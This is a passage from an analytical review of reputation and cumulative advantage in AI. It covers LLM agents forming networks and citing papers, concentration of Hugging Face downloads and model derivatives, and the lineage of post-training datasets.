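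Individuals can also lose their reputation through bad luck. *Reputational Learning and Network Dynamics* (Zhang and van der Schaar, 2016) models agents that judge one another from noisy results and cut ties with those that seem poor. This removes many poor partners, but a good agent can lose all its links after a run of bad results, and its former partners then stop learning about it. In the model, letting such agents return often enough reduces the damage, and a large enough subsidy for keeping links could improve the overall outcome. Scores never fall in the model by Gallarta-Sáenz and colleagues, so it probably understates the harm that reputation can do when people have to guess how good others are.

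### Would this describe AI developers choosing teachers?

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to choosing a partner is choosing a teacher model to train a new student model. The argument about being trapped in one approach applies only if teachers have different strengths that students can usefully combine. If the leading model does everything better than the others, developers lose little by choosing it. They could test this by training some students on data from the best teacher alone and others on the same amount of data from a mixture of teachers. If the students with several teachers never did better, the case for maintaining several approaches would be much weaker.

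The simulation resembles collaboration more than teaching. A beginner that meets an expert learns only if the items they combine happen to work, whereas a student model can learn a great deal from a teacher's outputs. Both partners in the simulation can gain from a meeting, but a teacher model does not improve by training a student. A community can still become trapped even if the teacher gains nothing, because if every developer trains on the same teacher's outputs, their models may come to share its approach.

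One approach could also spread much faster in AI than in the simulation, where only one pair meets at a time, because many developers can train on the same teacher at once. But a developer can also train one student on several teachers, which would help keep different approaches in use. This would help less if those teachers had themselves learned from the same source.

The leading teacher's share of use does not fully measure the danger. In the simulation, a minority working on the neglected line was enough to make the final discovery possible. The simulated agents all had the same preference for reputation, but real developers differ. A few who trained on unpopular models or developed their own methods might provide enough variety, though others would still have to notice their results and be able to use them.

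The values of γ in the simulation do not carry over to AI either, because download counts can differ far more than the agents' scores. An agent that knows every invention in both lines has a score of 73.8, only about 15 times a beginner's. If one model has 1,000 times as many downloads as another, a γ of just 0.9 gives it odds of about 500 to 1, close to the odds that an expert in one line has over a beginner at γ=3. People in the experiments van de Rijt reviewed generally had a γ below 1, but that measured their response to the number of earlier choices, so it does not show that they, or AI developers, are below the level at which the simulated populations began to get stuck. A researcher would have to estimate γ for the measure of reputation that developers use, and find out separately how much variety the next advance requires.

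## Language models choosing partners and sources

The simulated inventors in the previous section chose partners by a formula their designers wrote. With language models, researchers can present candidates and see which the models choose. Experiments so far have mainly tested which agents models work with and which papers they cite, and in both cases models tend to favour what is already prominent. It is less clear whether they respond to reputation or to quality. In the most detailed experiment, part of the effect comes from how the researchers selected the candidates.

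### Agents that build their own network

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let language-model agents form a communication network while they answered questions or debated. Each network had two types of agent, which differed in underlying model, assigned role or both. The evidence for each question came in five snippets, and each agent held only one, so it needed information from others.

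The network starts with two agents of each type and no links. It then grows for 100 steps through three kinds of event:

- In about a quarter of the steps, a new agent arrives and approaches existing agents.
- In another quarter, a new agent arrives and existing agents approach it.
- In the remaining half, existing agents approach one another.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy describe a testbed of 100 agents, but under the default settings a new agent arrives in only half of the steps, which would give about 54 agents by the end.

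Each step has three approaches, in which a sender writes a paragraph to persuade a receiver to collaborate. The receiver sees this pitch along with the sender's snippet, role and model name. It can refuse, or grant the sender some amount of three resources: text to exchange, extra rounds of communication and reasoning effort. Together, these amounts make up the weight of the link from sender to receiver. A program then rescales the weights so that every step adds the same total to the network. A link's weight therefore shows how well an approach did compared with the others in that step, not how much the receivers granted overall.

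The researchers measured a type's influence by dividing the total weight of its outgoing links by that of its incoming links. If a type has 60 percent of the outgoing weight and 50 percent of the incoming weight, its influence is 1.2 and the other type's is 0.8. This measure can miss concentration, because a type with 80 percent of both would score 1, the same as its rival. A type can also raise its score by giving little weight to others, even if others don't favour it as a sender.

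### Strong models and favoured roles

When the types differed only in their model, the stronger one usually became more influential. This happened with GPT-4.1 and its smaller version GPT-4.1-mini, with Gemini-3.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and with a large and a small Llama model. The gap varied with the task and the pair of models. In three comparisons across companies, proprietary models generally gained more influence than open ones.

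Receivers may have favoured the stronger models because those models wrote better pitches. But the receivers also saw the model names, so they may have relied on associations with those names from their training text, or favoured their own model family, as AI judges sometimes do. Swapping the names while keeping the pitches the same would separate these explanations, as the reviewing experiment did with authors' names.

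Even when every agent used the same model, agents told to explain gained more influence than agents told to verify, and proponents in a debate gained more than opponents. When the stronger Gemini model took the less influential role and the weaker one took the more influential role, the weaker model generally still had more influence.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect, meaning that capable agents stay on the margins. The term may be too strong, because an explainer's job is to supply information and a receiver may have good reason to want more of it. But the result shows that a few words in a prompt can matter more than the strength of the model, so an agent's central position is not reliable evidence that it is capable.

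### What central agents spread

To see how claims spread, Zhang and Krishnamurthy fixed the links of a finished network and ran five more rounds of communication, averaging the results over 50 questions. When the prominent agents were the more reliable ones, the share of agents with correct answers rose and the share repeating invented claims fell. When the prominent agents were less reliable, the opposite happened. They also report that both false claims and true evidence spread further from central agents than from peripheral ones. They present these results as graphs, and their text and caption describe the comparison differently, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

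They then weakened the favoured type's advantage by subtracting an amount β from the weight of its links to the other type. As β increased, the share of correct answers rose modestly in the network where the favoured agents were less reliable and fell gradually in the one where they were more reliable. The quality of answers in debates changed in the same way.

This supports the idea that concentration helps when the prominent agents are reliable and harms when they are not. However, β can only weaken the preference for prominent agents or, at zero, leave the network unchanged. The paper's claim that strengthening the preference would improve accuracy when the favoured agents are reliable is therefore extrapolated from the harm done by weakening it. All the agents in these tests also used the same Gemini model, so the differences in reliability must have come from something else, such as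 their roles or evidence.

### How much of the preference is built in?

The main weakness of the experiment is that its program shows agents from the more prominent type more often. To select an existing agent, the program first picks a type and then picks an agent of that type at random. If the types are R and B, the chance of picking R is

P(R) = (W_R + 1.5 N_R) / (W + 1.5 N)

where W_R is the total link weight of type R so far, N_R is the number of agents of that type, and W and N are the totals for both types. The program uses outgoing weight to pick senders and incoming weight to pick receivers. Zhang and Krishnamurthy defend this rule as realistic, since agents with limited resources cannot examine everyone.

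In the published prompts, receivers do not see how many links a sender has, so they cannot choose an agent for its popularity. Popularity leads to more popularity only through the program's selection of candidates. The program makes this selection by type, so one agent's success helps every agent of its type equally.

The default settings allow a rough calculation of how much the rule contributes. Suppose that type R makes up half of the agents and has a share s of all outgoing weight. If receivers treated both types alike, R's expected share of the outgoing weight added at the next step would, in the long run, be

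0.2 + 0.6s

A type with 70 percent of the existing weight would get only 62 percent of the new weight, so its lead would shrink. Shares move back towards 50 percent because each new agent's type is random and every agent has some baseline chance of selection. The rule alone therefore cannot keep one type ahead. It also applies equally to both types, so it cannot explain why stronger models and explainers led so consistently.

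The rule can magnify a preference that receivers already have. If their choices added 4 percentage points to R's share of the new weight at every step, R would settle at 60 percent under this rule, compared with 54 percent with exposure held equal for both types.

The same calculation explains why prominence settles at a stable level. Each step adds the same amount of weight, so it changes the shares less as the total grows. The shares stop changing when new weight is divided in the same proportions as existing weight. In the example, this happens when R has 60 percent. Above that level, R gets less than its current share of the new weight, and below it, R gets more. Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove a more general result, assuming that the network has only one stable level. When they fitted their equations to two pairs of models, the predicted shares were off by about 10 or 11 percent on average.

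At a stable split of 60 to 40, the gap in total weight keeps growing but the ratio does not. Because there is only one stable split, the network reaches the same shares in the long run whichever type leads at first. In the music markets, by contrast, different worlds produced different hits. Early luck can still matter in a short run. By the same calculation, a type that happened to have 70 percent of the outgoing weight at step 10 would still have about 57 percent at step 100.

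Zhang and Krishnamurthy also compared one of their networks with a random network in which every pair of agents is equally likely to be linked. Theirs had a few highly connected agents, which are rare in such random networks. The links therefore formed unevenly, but the agents' preferences may not be the reason, because older agents have more opportunities to form links. Under the default settings, even a program that picked existing agents at random would make each of the original four a sender about 12 times in 100 steps, and an agent that arrived halfway through about three times, not counting any approaches it made on arrival.

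A better comparison would keep the same program but replace the receivers' decisions with random weights. Another would keep the decisions but give every agent equal exposure.

### Choosing from candidates picked at random

In *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2025) come closer to equal exposure. In one experiment, they built 200-member networks one member at a time. A language model acting for each newcomer saw all the existing members and their links, then chose one to connect with. Every model chose well-connected members more often than chance. GPT-3.5 had a weaker preference than newer models, and GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 favoured the best-connected member so strongly that their networks resembled stars centred on that member.

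The program did not hide unpopular members, so this preference came from the models. But the members were anonymous and the models knew little about them except their links, which makes the preference for popular members less surprising.

The researchers therefore also used real networks of college friends, phone users and company employees. They removed one of a person's links, then offered the model that contact along with other candidates picked at random. The model could see the candidates' attributes as well as their links. To analyse the choices, Papachristou and Yuan used a formula much like the one for selection strength:

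P(j) ∝ d_j^a × w_j^b × c_j^c

d_j is the number of links candidate j has, w_j is the candidate's similarity to the person choosing, and c_j is the number of contacts the two share. The exponent a plays the role of γ, after accounting for similarity and shared contacts. The researchers rescaled the variables before fitting the formula, so the exponents are only roughly comparable with values of γ from other studies. The table gives the ranges across five models reported in an earlier version of the paper, Papachristou and Yuan (2024).

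| Network | Exponent for popularity (a) | Exponent for similarity (b) |
|---|---|---|
| College friends (three networks) | 0.18 to 0.46 | 0.47 to 2.57 |
| Phone users | 0.21 to 0.54 | 0.21 to 3.92 |
| Company employees | 0.42 to 1.38 | −2.44 to −0.36 |

In the friendship networks, popularity mattered less than similarity, and its exponent, γ, was well below 1, the level at which a leader can keep its proportional lead. In the company network, γ was above 1 for three of the five models. The models also preferred people unlike the person choosing in that network, because they often linked subordinates to managers. Since γ varies with the setting, researchers can't assume that a value measured in one setting applies in another. For example, a developer's agent choosing a dataset may behave differently from a model choosing a friend.

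In another version of the experiment, a recommender system chose the candidates based partly on popularity and similarity. The recommender strengthened the dominant preference but mostly left the order of preferences unchanged. The result fits the calculation for Zhang and Krishnamurthy's network, where selective exposure magnified an existing preference.

Papachristou and Yuan also gave the same choices to about 200 people. Popularity, similarity and shared contacts had the same order of importance for people as for the models. But repeated decisions by one model were much more alike than decisions by different people. If many agents run on the same model, they may make fewer of the unusual choices that keep less popular candidates in use. The models in this study are now old, and the differences between them suggest that the results may not hold for current models.

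### An early simulation of competing restaurants

A 2023 simulation shows how being chosen can help a competitor improve what it offers. In *CompeteAI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to run two restaurants and to play 50 customers, who chose between the restaurants every day for 15 days. Customers could read reviews, and managers could use the reviews to change their menus.

In the run the researchers describe in detail, most customers chose the same restaurant on the first day. It received more reviews and a higher average score (7.2 compared with 6.0), which attracted more customers and showed the manager what to improve. But its dishes were also better from the start, so its success cannot be attributed to an early lead alone. A better test would have given both restaurants identical dishes and assigned the first reviews at random.

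The researchers counted a run as winner-take-all if one restaurant kept more than 80 percent of customers after the fifth day. This happened in six of nine runs where customers chose individually, but in one of six where families, friends or colleagues decided together. Groups mentioned reputation less often as a reason for their choice and were more interested in trying something new. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 12 percent of the time. The results illustrate how feedback could help a popular AI developer improve its next model, but they are weak evidence about how often that happens.

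### Models recommending papers

Choosing a paper to cite is more like choosing a dataset or a base model than choosing a partner, because the source gains nothing directly from being chosen. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to suggest references from memory for papers from leading AI conferences, all published after its training data ended. Its suggestions resembled human choices but leaned further towards highly cited papers. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) found the same preference across scientific fields.

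*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that language models also favour prestigious journals and conferences, but that their biases by gender, ethnicity and country are weaker than those in human citations, or even slightly corrected.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing, then asked six models to write replacements with the same number of references. The models saw the sentences before and after the gap, the paper's title and the section heading. The researchers could then compare the models' citations directly with those the human authors had chosen in the same places.

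The models' references were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as the human ones, and the gap was largest when a sentence cited work to support a claim. When a sentence criticised or contrasted with earlier work, the gap was much smaller, and two models chose less cited papers than people did. The models often turned criticism into support, and 11 to 17 percent of their citations were contrasting, compared with 19 percent of the human ones.

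Liu and colleagues also found that models preferred older papers, whereas Algaba and colleagues had found a preference for recent ones. All the papers that the models in Liu's study were completing appeared after their training data ended, so the models may have favored older work because they had not seen the newest. But the preference remained when the researchers looked only at work published early enough for every model to know.

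Human authors had a different bias, citing themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10 percent of cases. The corresponding figure for the models, which mostly lack such personal connections, was at most 1.6 percent. These figures cover only the minority of references for which the researchers could trace a connection between the authors. Still, they suggest that relying on a model could help a researcher find work outside their own circle but make little-known papers harder to find.

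### Remembered fame or recognised quality?

A model could favour highly cited papers without judging their quality, because it has more chances to learn a paper's title the more often the paper appears in the training text. It can then recall famous papers more easily and accurately than obscure ones.

Liu and colleagues could match 87 percent of the human references to real publications, but only 40 to 82 percent of the models' references, and they left out the rest, which may also have skewed the measurements. If models make more mistakes when recalling obscure papers, the remaining references will be more famous, on average, than the papers the models were trying to cite. The researchers found similar results when they used only passages for which every model had produced a real reference, but this does not remove the problem because it still excludes the references that could not be matched.

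Other evidence suggests that models copy habits from their training text. Mobini, Holst and colleagues, in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, compared GPT-4o's reference lists for 10,000 papers with the real lists and with random ones from the same fields. The links among the papers GPT-4o suggested were much like those in the human lists and unlike those in the random ones, but the content of the titles and abstracts still distinguished its lists from the human ones. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) found that most of the models tested were more likely than people to ask for a source for sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed". The paper attributes this to training data, but the finding is about which sentences need a source, not which source a model picks.

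These findings don't rule out that language models are responding to quality. Highly cited papers may be more useful on average, and human choices are not a neutral standard for comparison, partly because people cite their friends.

Search might make a model rely less on memory, since it could read papers it had never seen. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to the web, it still wrote about earlier work in much the same uncritical tone, but they did not test whether it still preferred highly cited papers. A search engine that ranks results by popularity could also reintroduce that bias.

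The models in Papachristou and Yuan's networks preferred popular strangers. Memory cannot explain this preference, because the network members were anonymous and only the prompt showed how popular they were. Reputation can therefore reach a model through its training or its prompt. Changing the citation count shown beside the same abstract would test the effect of reputation in the prompt. Testing the effect of reputation learned in training is harder, because it requires papers of similar quality that appeared in the training text at very different rates.

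A preference for famous papers, even if proven, would lead to cumulative advantage only if authors accepted the models' suggestions and the extra citations made later models more likely to recommend the same papers. These studies compare choices at one time, so they cannot show whether this happens. The same evidence is missing for AI agents that recommend base models from memory. Their recommendations might help well-known models stay popular, but an agent relying on memory could not recommend a model released after its training data ended.

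## Which open models others build on

Developers often leave a public record when they choose a base model, much of it on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can take a base model from there, adapt it and upload the result with a label naming the original. These records show how concentrated the choices are and how long the leading models keep their lead, but the reasons for the choices are harder to work out.

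### Measuring concentration

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. This removed more than half of the site's 1.88 million models but only 2.4 percent of the downloads, leaving 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

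They used two measures of concentration. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the developers' squared shares, so it mostly reflects the largest developers. It is close to 0 when there are many small developers and 1 when one developer has everything. The Gini coefficient, also used to measure inequality in the music markets, compares all the developers with one another. The table gives an example with four developers that have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of downloads.

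| Case | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| The same four, plus 96 developers with almost no downloads | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| The developer with 30 percent only repackages the leader's model, and the leader gets the credit | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Hugging Face resembles the second case. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report the site published in August 2026, reports that 85.6 percent of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. With so many little-used models, a high Gini coefficient is almost guaranteed, so the HHI is a better guide to whether a few developers dominate.

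The third case shows why it matters who gets credit for an adapted model. For some analyses, Longpre and colleagues credited each download to the original base model. According to a revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, they followed the recorded links from each model to its parent until they reached one with no known parent, using the first parent listed if there were several. In the project's Hugging Face data, a repackaged copy of Qwen3-8B comes from an online community with no home country, but this rule credits it to China and to Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

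Crediting base models can also make the market look less concentrated. When Longpre and colleagues credited downloads to uploaders, the account that uploaded this copy, lmstudio-community, had the largest share of recent downloads, 16.4 percent. It repackages models from many companies, including Google, so crediting base models divides that share among those companies.

### Three American firms, then many developers, then DeepSeek and Qwen

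Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of open-model downloads, and the top 100 developers for over 90 percent. Most of the popular models turned text into numbers that other programs could use for search or classification, rather than generating text.

Downloads then became less concentrated. The release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 led thousands of people to make and share their own versions, often to produce a particular artistic style. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 percent to more than half.

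Downloads of open models started to become more concentrated again in 2025. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had 9.6 percent of downloads and Qwen had 4.6 percent. These figures count downloads by uploader, so they leave out copies that others repackaged. Even so, the two were far less dominant than the three American firms had been a few years earlier.

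Longpre and colleagues suggest that the market moves in cycles, in which a new technology opens it up and the leaders of the next wave then consolidate it. They observed only one fall and the beginning of one rise, which is not much evidence for a cycle. But the fall and rise do not seem to depend on how they treated old models. Their main analysis counted only downloads of models less than a year old, and the revised version found the same fall and rise with a six-month limit and with no limit.

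Three groups that train no base models of their own, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads. Lmstudio-community alone had more downloads than DeepSeek. These groups convert models into formats that suit particular programs, or quantize them, which means storing the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Many people can run a large model only after someone has converted or quantized it, so these groups influence which models are easy to use.

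### What downloads leave out

Downloads are a poor measure of how often developers train new models from an existing one. A company can download a model once and train a hundred new models from it, and many other people download a model only to use it as it is. An automated test may also download the same model every day without training anything. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, which automatically downloads an old model called OPT-125M whenever developers test vLLM.

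Download counts also favour small models. Lambert and Brand (2026) note in *The ATOM Report* that a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Small models are cheaper to run, and automated tests load them more often.

China's measured share of model downloads can vary widely with the counting method. Longpre and colleagues put its share of recent downloads at 17.1 percent, while The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports 44.2 percent from the same project. The second figure is based on 2.7 billion downloads of Chinese models, more than Longpre and colleagues counted for the whole site over five years. It probably comes from the project's public dashboard, which uses less precise data than the paper. Hugging Face (2026) gives 41 percent for the past year.

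### Model families

The labels that link adapted models to their originals are a more direct measure of which models others build on. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used them in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models. A base model is the root of a tree, and its children are the models that developers made directly from it. Some children are fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further. Others are quantized copies, and others are adapters, small sets of extra weights used with the original.

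The family tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, contains 147 models over five generations. Of the base model's 18 children, 13 are quantized copies and five are fine-tuned, so counting every derivative would exaggerate how often developers trained Granite further. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own.

The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Cumulative advantage would produce the fast phase, but new products often spread this way even when nobody cares about reputation, because people need time to hear about them. The slowdown suggests that a family's popularity has limits, perhaps because developers move on to newer models. Laufer and colleagues chose these families because they had become the largest, so we can't tell from them how often other families started well but stayed small.

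Laufer and colleagues also found that siblings, meaning models with the same parent, resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. Random changes would have the opposite effect. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child changes two of them at random. Each child shares eight traits with the parent, but two children will usually share only six or seven with each other. But if both children change the same two traits in the same way, they share eight with the parent and all ten with each other.

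Changes from parent to child tended to go in the same direction. Parents often supported many languages, while their children more often listed only English. Licences usually became less restrictive, and the children's documentation was about half as long as their parents'. The comparison used the descriptions attached to the models, so it does not show that siblings behave alike. Some of the resemblance may come from the software that developers use for fine-tuning, because about 30 percent of derivatives have documentation containing the phrase "automatically generated" or a variant of it.

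A popular base model can still pass on its weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) cites evidence that prompts designed to attack a base model work better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts designed to attack unrelated models. So if many developers build on the same model, one flaw in it can affect all of their models.

Family trees are also incomplete. Ogawa and colleagues point out that labels are optional and nobody checks them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) mentions models that their makers presented as independent but that seem to be fine-tuned versions of existing ones. Models that companies adapt privately don't appear in the trees. Because developers often release each size of a model as a separate base, Laufer and colleagues' trees can also split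 one company's models into several families.

### The most adapted models in 2026

By August 2026, Qwen was the most common starting point for derived models. Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models. Qwen had 4.7 times as many derivatives as Meta's Llama, which implies about 32,000 for Llama. Developers had added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the year. Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000 derivatives (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*).

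These totals are hard to compare with earlier ones. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that more than 113,000 models used Qwen as a base by mid-2025. But subtracting about 200 models a day from the August total gives only about 110,000 at the start of 2026. The two counts must use different definitions, so the difference between them does not measure Qwen's growth.

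Lambert and Brand provide a more consistent series. They followed about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT and counted new derivatives each month. They left out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted to run on a personal computer. The table shows how quickly the leaders changed.

| Developer | Earlier share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 |
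|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | 57% (December 2023, its peak) | At most 4% |
| Meta (Llama) | 44% (August 2024, its peak) | 11% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1% (January 2024) | 69% |

The figure for Mistral in 2026 is an upper limit because Lambert and Brand give 4 percent as the share for all European developers.

### Why didn't the early leaders stay ahead?

Derivatives are clearly concentrated, but a simple rule that popularity leads to more popularity cannot explain this turnover. With a selection strength (γ) of 1, a family that starts with 1 percent of derivatives should stay near 1 percent, and with a higher γ it should fall further behind. With a lower γ, newcomers should catch up, but only towards equal shares. Qwen must have had some other advantage to reach 69 percent.

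Individual models can also lose early leads. Lambert and Brand compared each new model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. MiniMax M2.1 had 4.2 times as many downloads as this benchmark after a week but only 0.8 times after 90 days. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 1.6 times to 9.6 times over the same period. Lambert and Brand picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often early leads fade.

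However, turnover does not rule out cumulative advantage, because an established name might slow a decline without preventing it. Meta and Google each kept about 10 percent of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026 despite releasing few new models. But on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many models, Meta's share of the text processed by leading open models fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August, because it no longer had a model in the monthly top ten.

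Developers who have adapted a model may find it harder to switch, which could explain the difference. An OpenRouter customer can often change models by changing a name in a request, while a developer who has adapted Llama may have training scripts and test results that would take time to replace. But the two measures also cover different users. OpenRouter customers mostly used a few large models, and small models are easier to adapt, so the difference could also arise if Meta's small models stayed competitive for longer than its large ones.

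An advantage can also pass from one model to its successor. Qwen rose over several generations: Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, Qwen 3 in April 2025 and Qwen 3.5 in February 2026. Developers who already knew the family may have found the next version easier to adopt, and Alibaba may have learned from their complaints. That would fit the prediction that being chosen makes a source more capable later, but the counts of derivatives cannot show whether Alibaba's new models improved because developers had used the old ones.

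### Reputation and the other reasons to choose a model

Quality is the most obvious alternative to reputation as an explanation for a model's popularity. If every developer picks the best model, a tiny difference in quality can give one model the whole market without any Matthew effect. Lambert and Brand make a similar point about open models, where they found a much larger gap in adoption than in performance.

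They also found that the change in quality came before the change in downloads. On Arena, where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads about seven months later. Because the voting was blind, reputation could not have produced the Arena result. But the model that took the lead was DeepSeek's large V3, while most of Qwen's downloads were of small models, so the timing doesn't show that developers chose Qwen because its models were better.

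The range of sizes a company publishes matters too. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Some of these companies publish almost nothing small enough to run on an ordinary computer. A developer who needs a small model may pass over them whatever their reputation, so a fair test of reputation's effect has to compare models of similar size.

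A developer's name does not determine how often its models are downloaded. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a benchmark for models of the same size and age. GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 are both very large models from the Chinese company Z.ai, but GLM-5 had 20 times its benchmark after 30 days, while GLM-4.7 never reached its benchmark during the period they followed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had about 20 times its benchmark after six months. OpenAI's fame may have helped, but the comparison cannot separate it from the model's quality or convenient size.

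Licences probably influence companies more than hobbyists. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face attributes Qwen's lead to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use with few conditions. Lambert and Brand give similar reasons for the earlier success of Llama 3. But Laufer and colleagues found that 15 percent of fine-tuned models had a different licence from the model they were built on. The new licence was usually less restrictive, and the change sometimes seemed to break the original terms. Developers who ignore a licence may not care much about it when they choose a model.

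Software support is the most likely source of lock-in, where people stay with a model because switching is hard, even when a better one is available. An adapter trained for one set of weights generally won't work with another, so a large library of adapters is a reason to keep the original model. Lock-in can last for years. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in 2022, yet a copy of it was the second most downloaded model in Longpre and colleagues' ranking for the year to August 2025. The ranking was supposed to cover only models created in that year, so it must have counted a new upload of the old model as new.

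A popular model can also gain software support without help from its original developer. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers, of which Qwen published only 54. Each conversion makes a Qwen model easier for others to use, which could plausibly lead more people to choose it. Rai describes the same cycle, in which more users create more derivatives and these attract more users, but does not test it.

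Conversions can also weaken lock-in. Once models from several companies are available in the same format, a user can replace one file with another and keep the same program. People may then depend more on the format and the groups that repackage models than on any one base model. Whether this helps lesser-known developers depends on how quickly repackagers convert their models compared with Qwen's.

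The most famous models can also differ from the most used. The AI Wire reports that only one model appears in both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most "liked" on Hugging Face, and that no model from 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded are dated 2022, though some are probably older, because Hugging Face gave every earlier model a date of March 2022 when it began recording creation dates. Their continued downloads could come from users who are locked in, users who are satisfied, or automated programs that nobody has updated.

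Repackaged models offer a better way to isolate the effect of reputation. Different accounts often upload nearly identical conversions of the same model, so quality, licence and size hardly vary. A researcher could compare how quickly downloads grow for well-known and unknown uploaders who publish the same conversion on the same day. The researcher could then show developers the same files under randomly assigned names to rule out the effect of programs that recommend particular accounts.

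## Which datasets later datasets are made from

Developers rarely write a post-training dataset from scratch. More often they take questions from existing datasets and filter, rewrite or combine them, or have a model write new answers. A popular dataset can therefore shape models whose developers never downloaded it. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) traced 83 prominent post-training datasets back to the earlier datasets that went into them. Their graph contains 430 datasets and 971 links between them.

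### How the tracing works

Developers describe their sources in papers, blogs, code repositories and Hugging Face pages, and seldom in a standard form. Li and colleagues used AI agents to read these documents. For each dataset, the agents took four steps:

1. They confirmed that the dataset was on Hugging Face and worked out its release date.
2. They collected the documents describing it.
3. They listed the datasets that went into it, leaving out any that the documents mentioned only as tests or comparisons. For each source, they recorded the supporting evidence, how the developers had used it and how confident the agents were.
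4. They matched informal names to official ones and deleted any link in which the source was newer than the dataset supposedly made from it.

The agents then repeated the process for each source. They stopped at root datasets, which have no identifiable sources or date from before 2020.

The system dropped links without verifiable evidence and sent low-confidence ones to human reviewers. Errors the system was confident about could still get through, and Li and colleagues give no error rate for the finished graph. The agents also could not find sources that developers had not documented, so some datasets that appear to be roots may come from others.

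Comparing the questions themselves avoids this last problem. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the questions in 13 datasets used for reinforcement learning, where a program rewards a model for correct answers, and in the larger collections behind them. They looked for identical questions first, then for similar ones, which they checked by hand. Over 99.7 percent of the 1.45 million questions came from 20 original sources, and the five largest supplied 70 percent. A few sources can still supply many questions, since the largest alone contained 342,217.

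### The most reused datasets

In Li and colleagues' graph, MATH, a collection of competition problems, is a source for 19 other datasets. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is a source for 14, and NuminaMath-CoT for 13. NuminaMath draws on both MATH and GSM8K, so MATH is also an indirect source for datasets whose developers never used it themselves. MATH's 19 direct links are still only 2 percent of all links in the graph.

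| Area | Most reused dataset | Datasets it feeds | Average depth | Share of datasets that are roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 19 | 2.92 | 38% |
| Code | TACO | 11 | 2.12 | 44% |
| General | FLAN | 7 | 1.05 | 68% |
| Science | Five tied | 3 | 2.82 | 48% |

Depth is the number of generations of earlier datasets behind a dataset. Li and colleagues conclude that developers repeatedly refine mathematics data, but build general datasets from many sources at once. Four large, mostly general collections account for about a third of the links in the graph.

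But the contrast in depth depends on which datasets the average includes. Li and colleagues' averages appear to count roots, which have a depth of zero, and most general datasets are roots. Without roots, the averages would be about 4.7 for mathematics and 3.3 for general data. *OpenDataArena* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, measured depth from the leading datasets in each area and found averages of 5.18 for mathematics and 4.83 for general data. The leading general datasets may therefore have almost as long an ancestry as the leading mathematics ones.

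### Fewer new root datasets

The number of new general-purpose root datasets fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025, while the number of new mathematics datasets made from earlier ones rose from 18 to 33. Li and colleagues suggest that developers have largely finished collecting general text and moved on to specialised reasoning data.

The method probably exaggerates the fall. Because the agents worked backwards from 83 datasets, a new root could enter the graph only if it was one of the 83 or if another dataset in the graph had already used it. Roots released in 2025 had little time to be used in other datasets. A fairer comparison would count how many roots from each year were used in another dataset within, say, six months of release.

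### How test questions spread

Reuse can also pass on errors. One of the most serious is contamination, where benchmark questions end up in training data. A model trained on that data may score well because it has already seen the questions.

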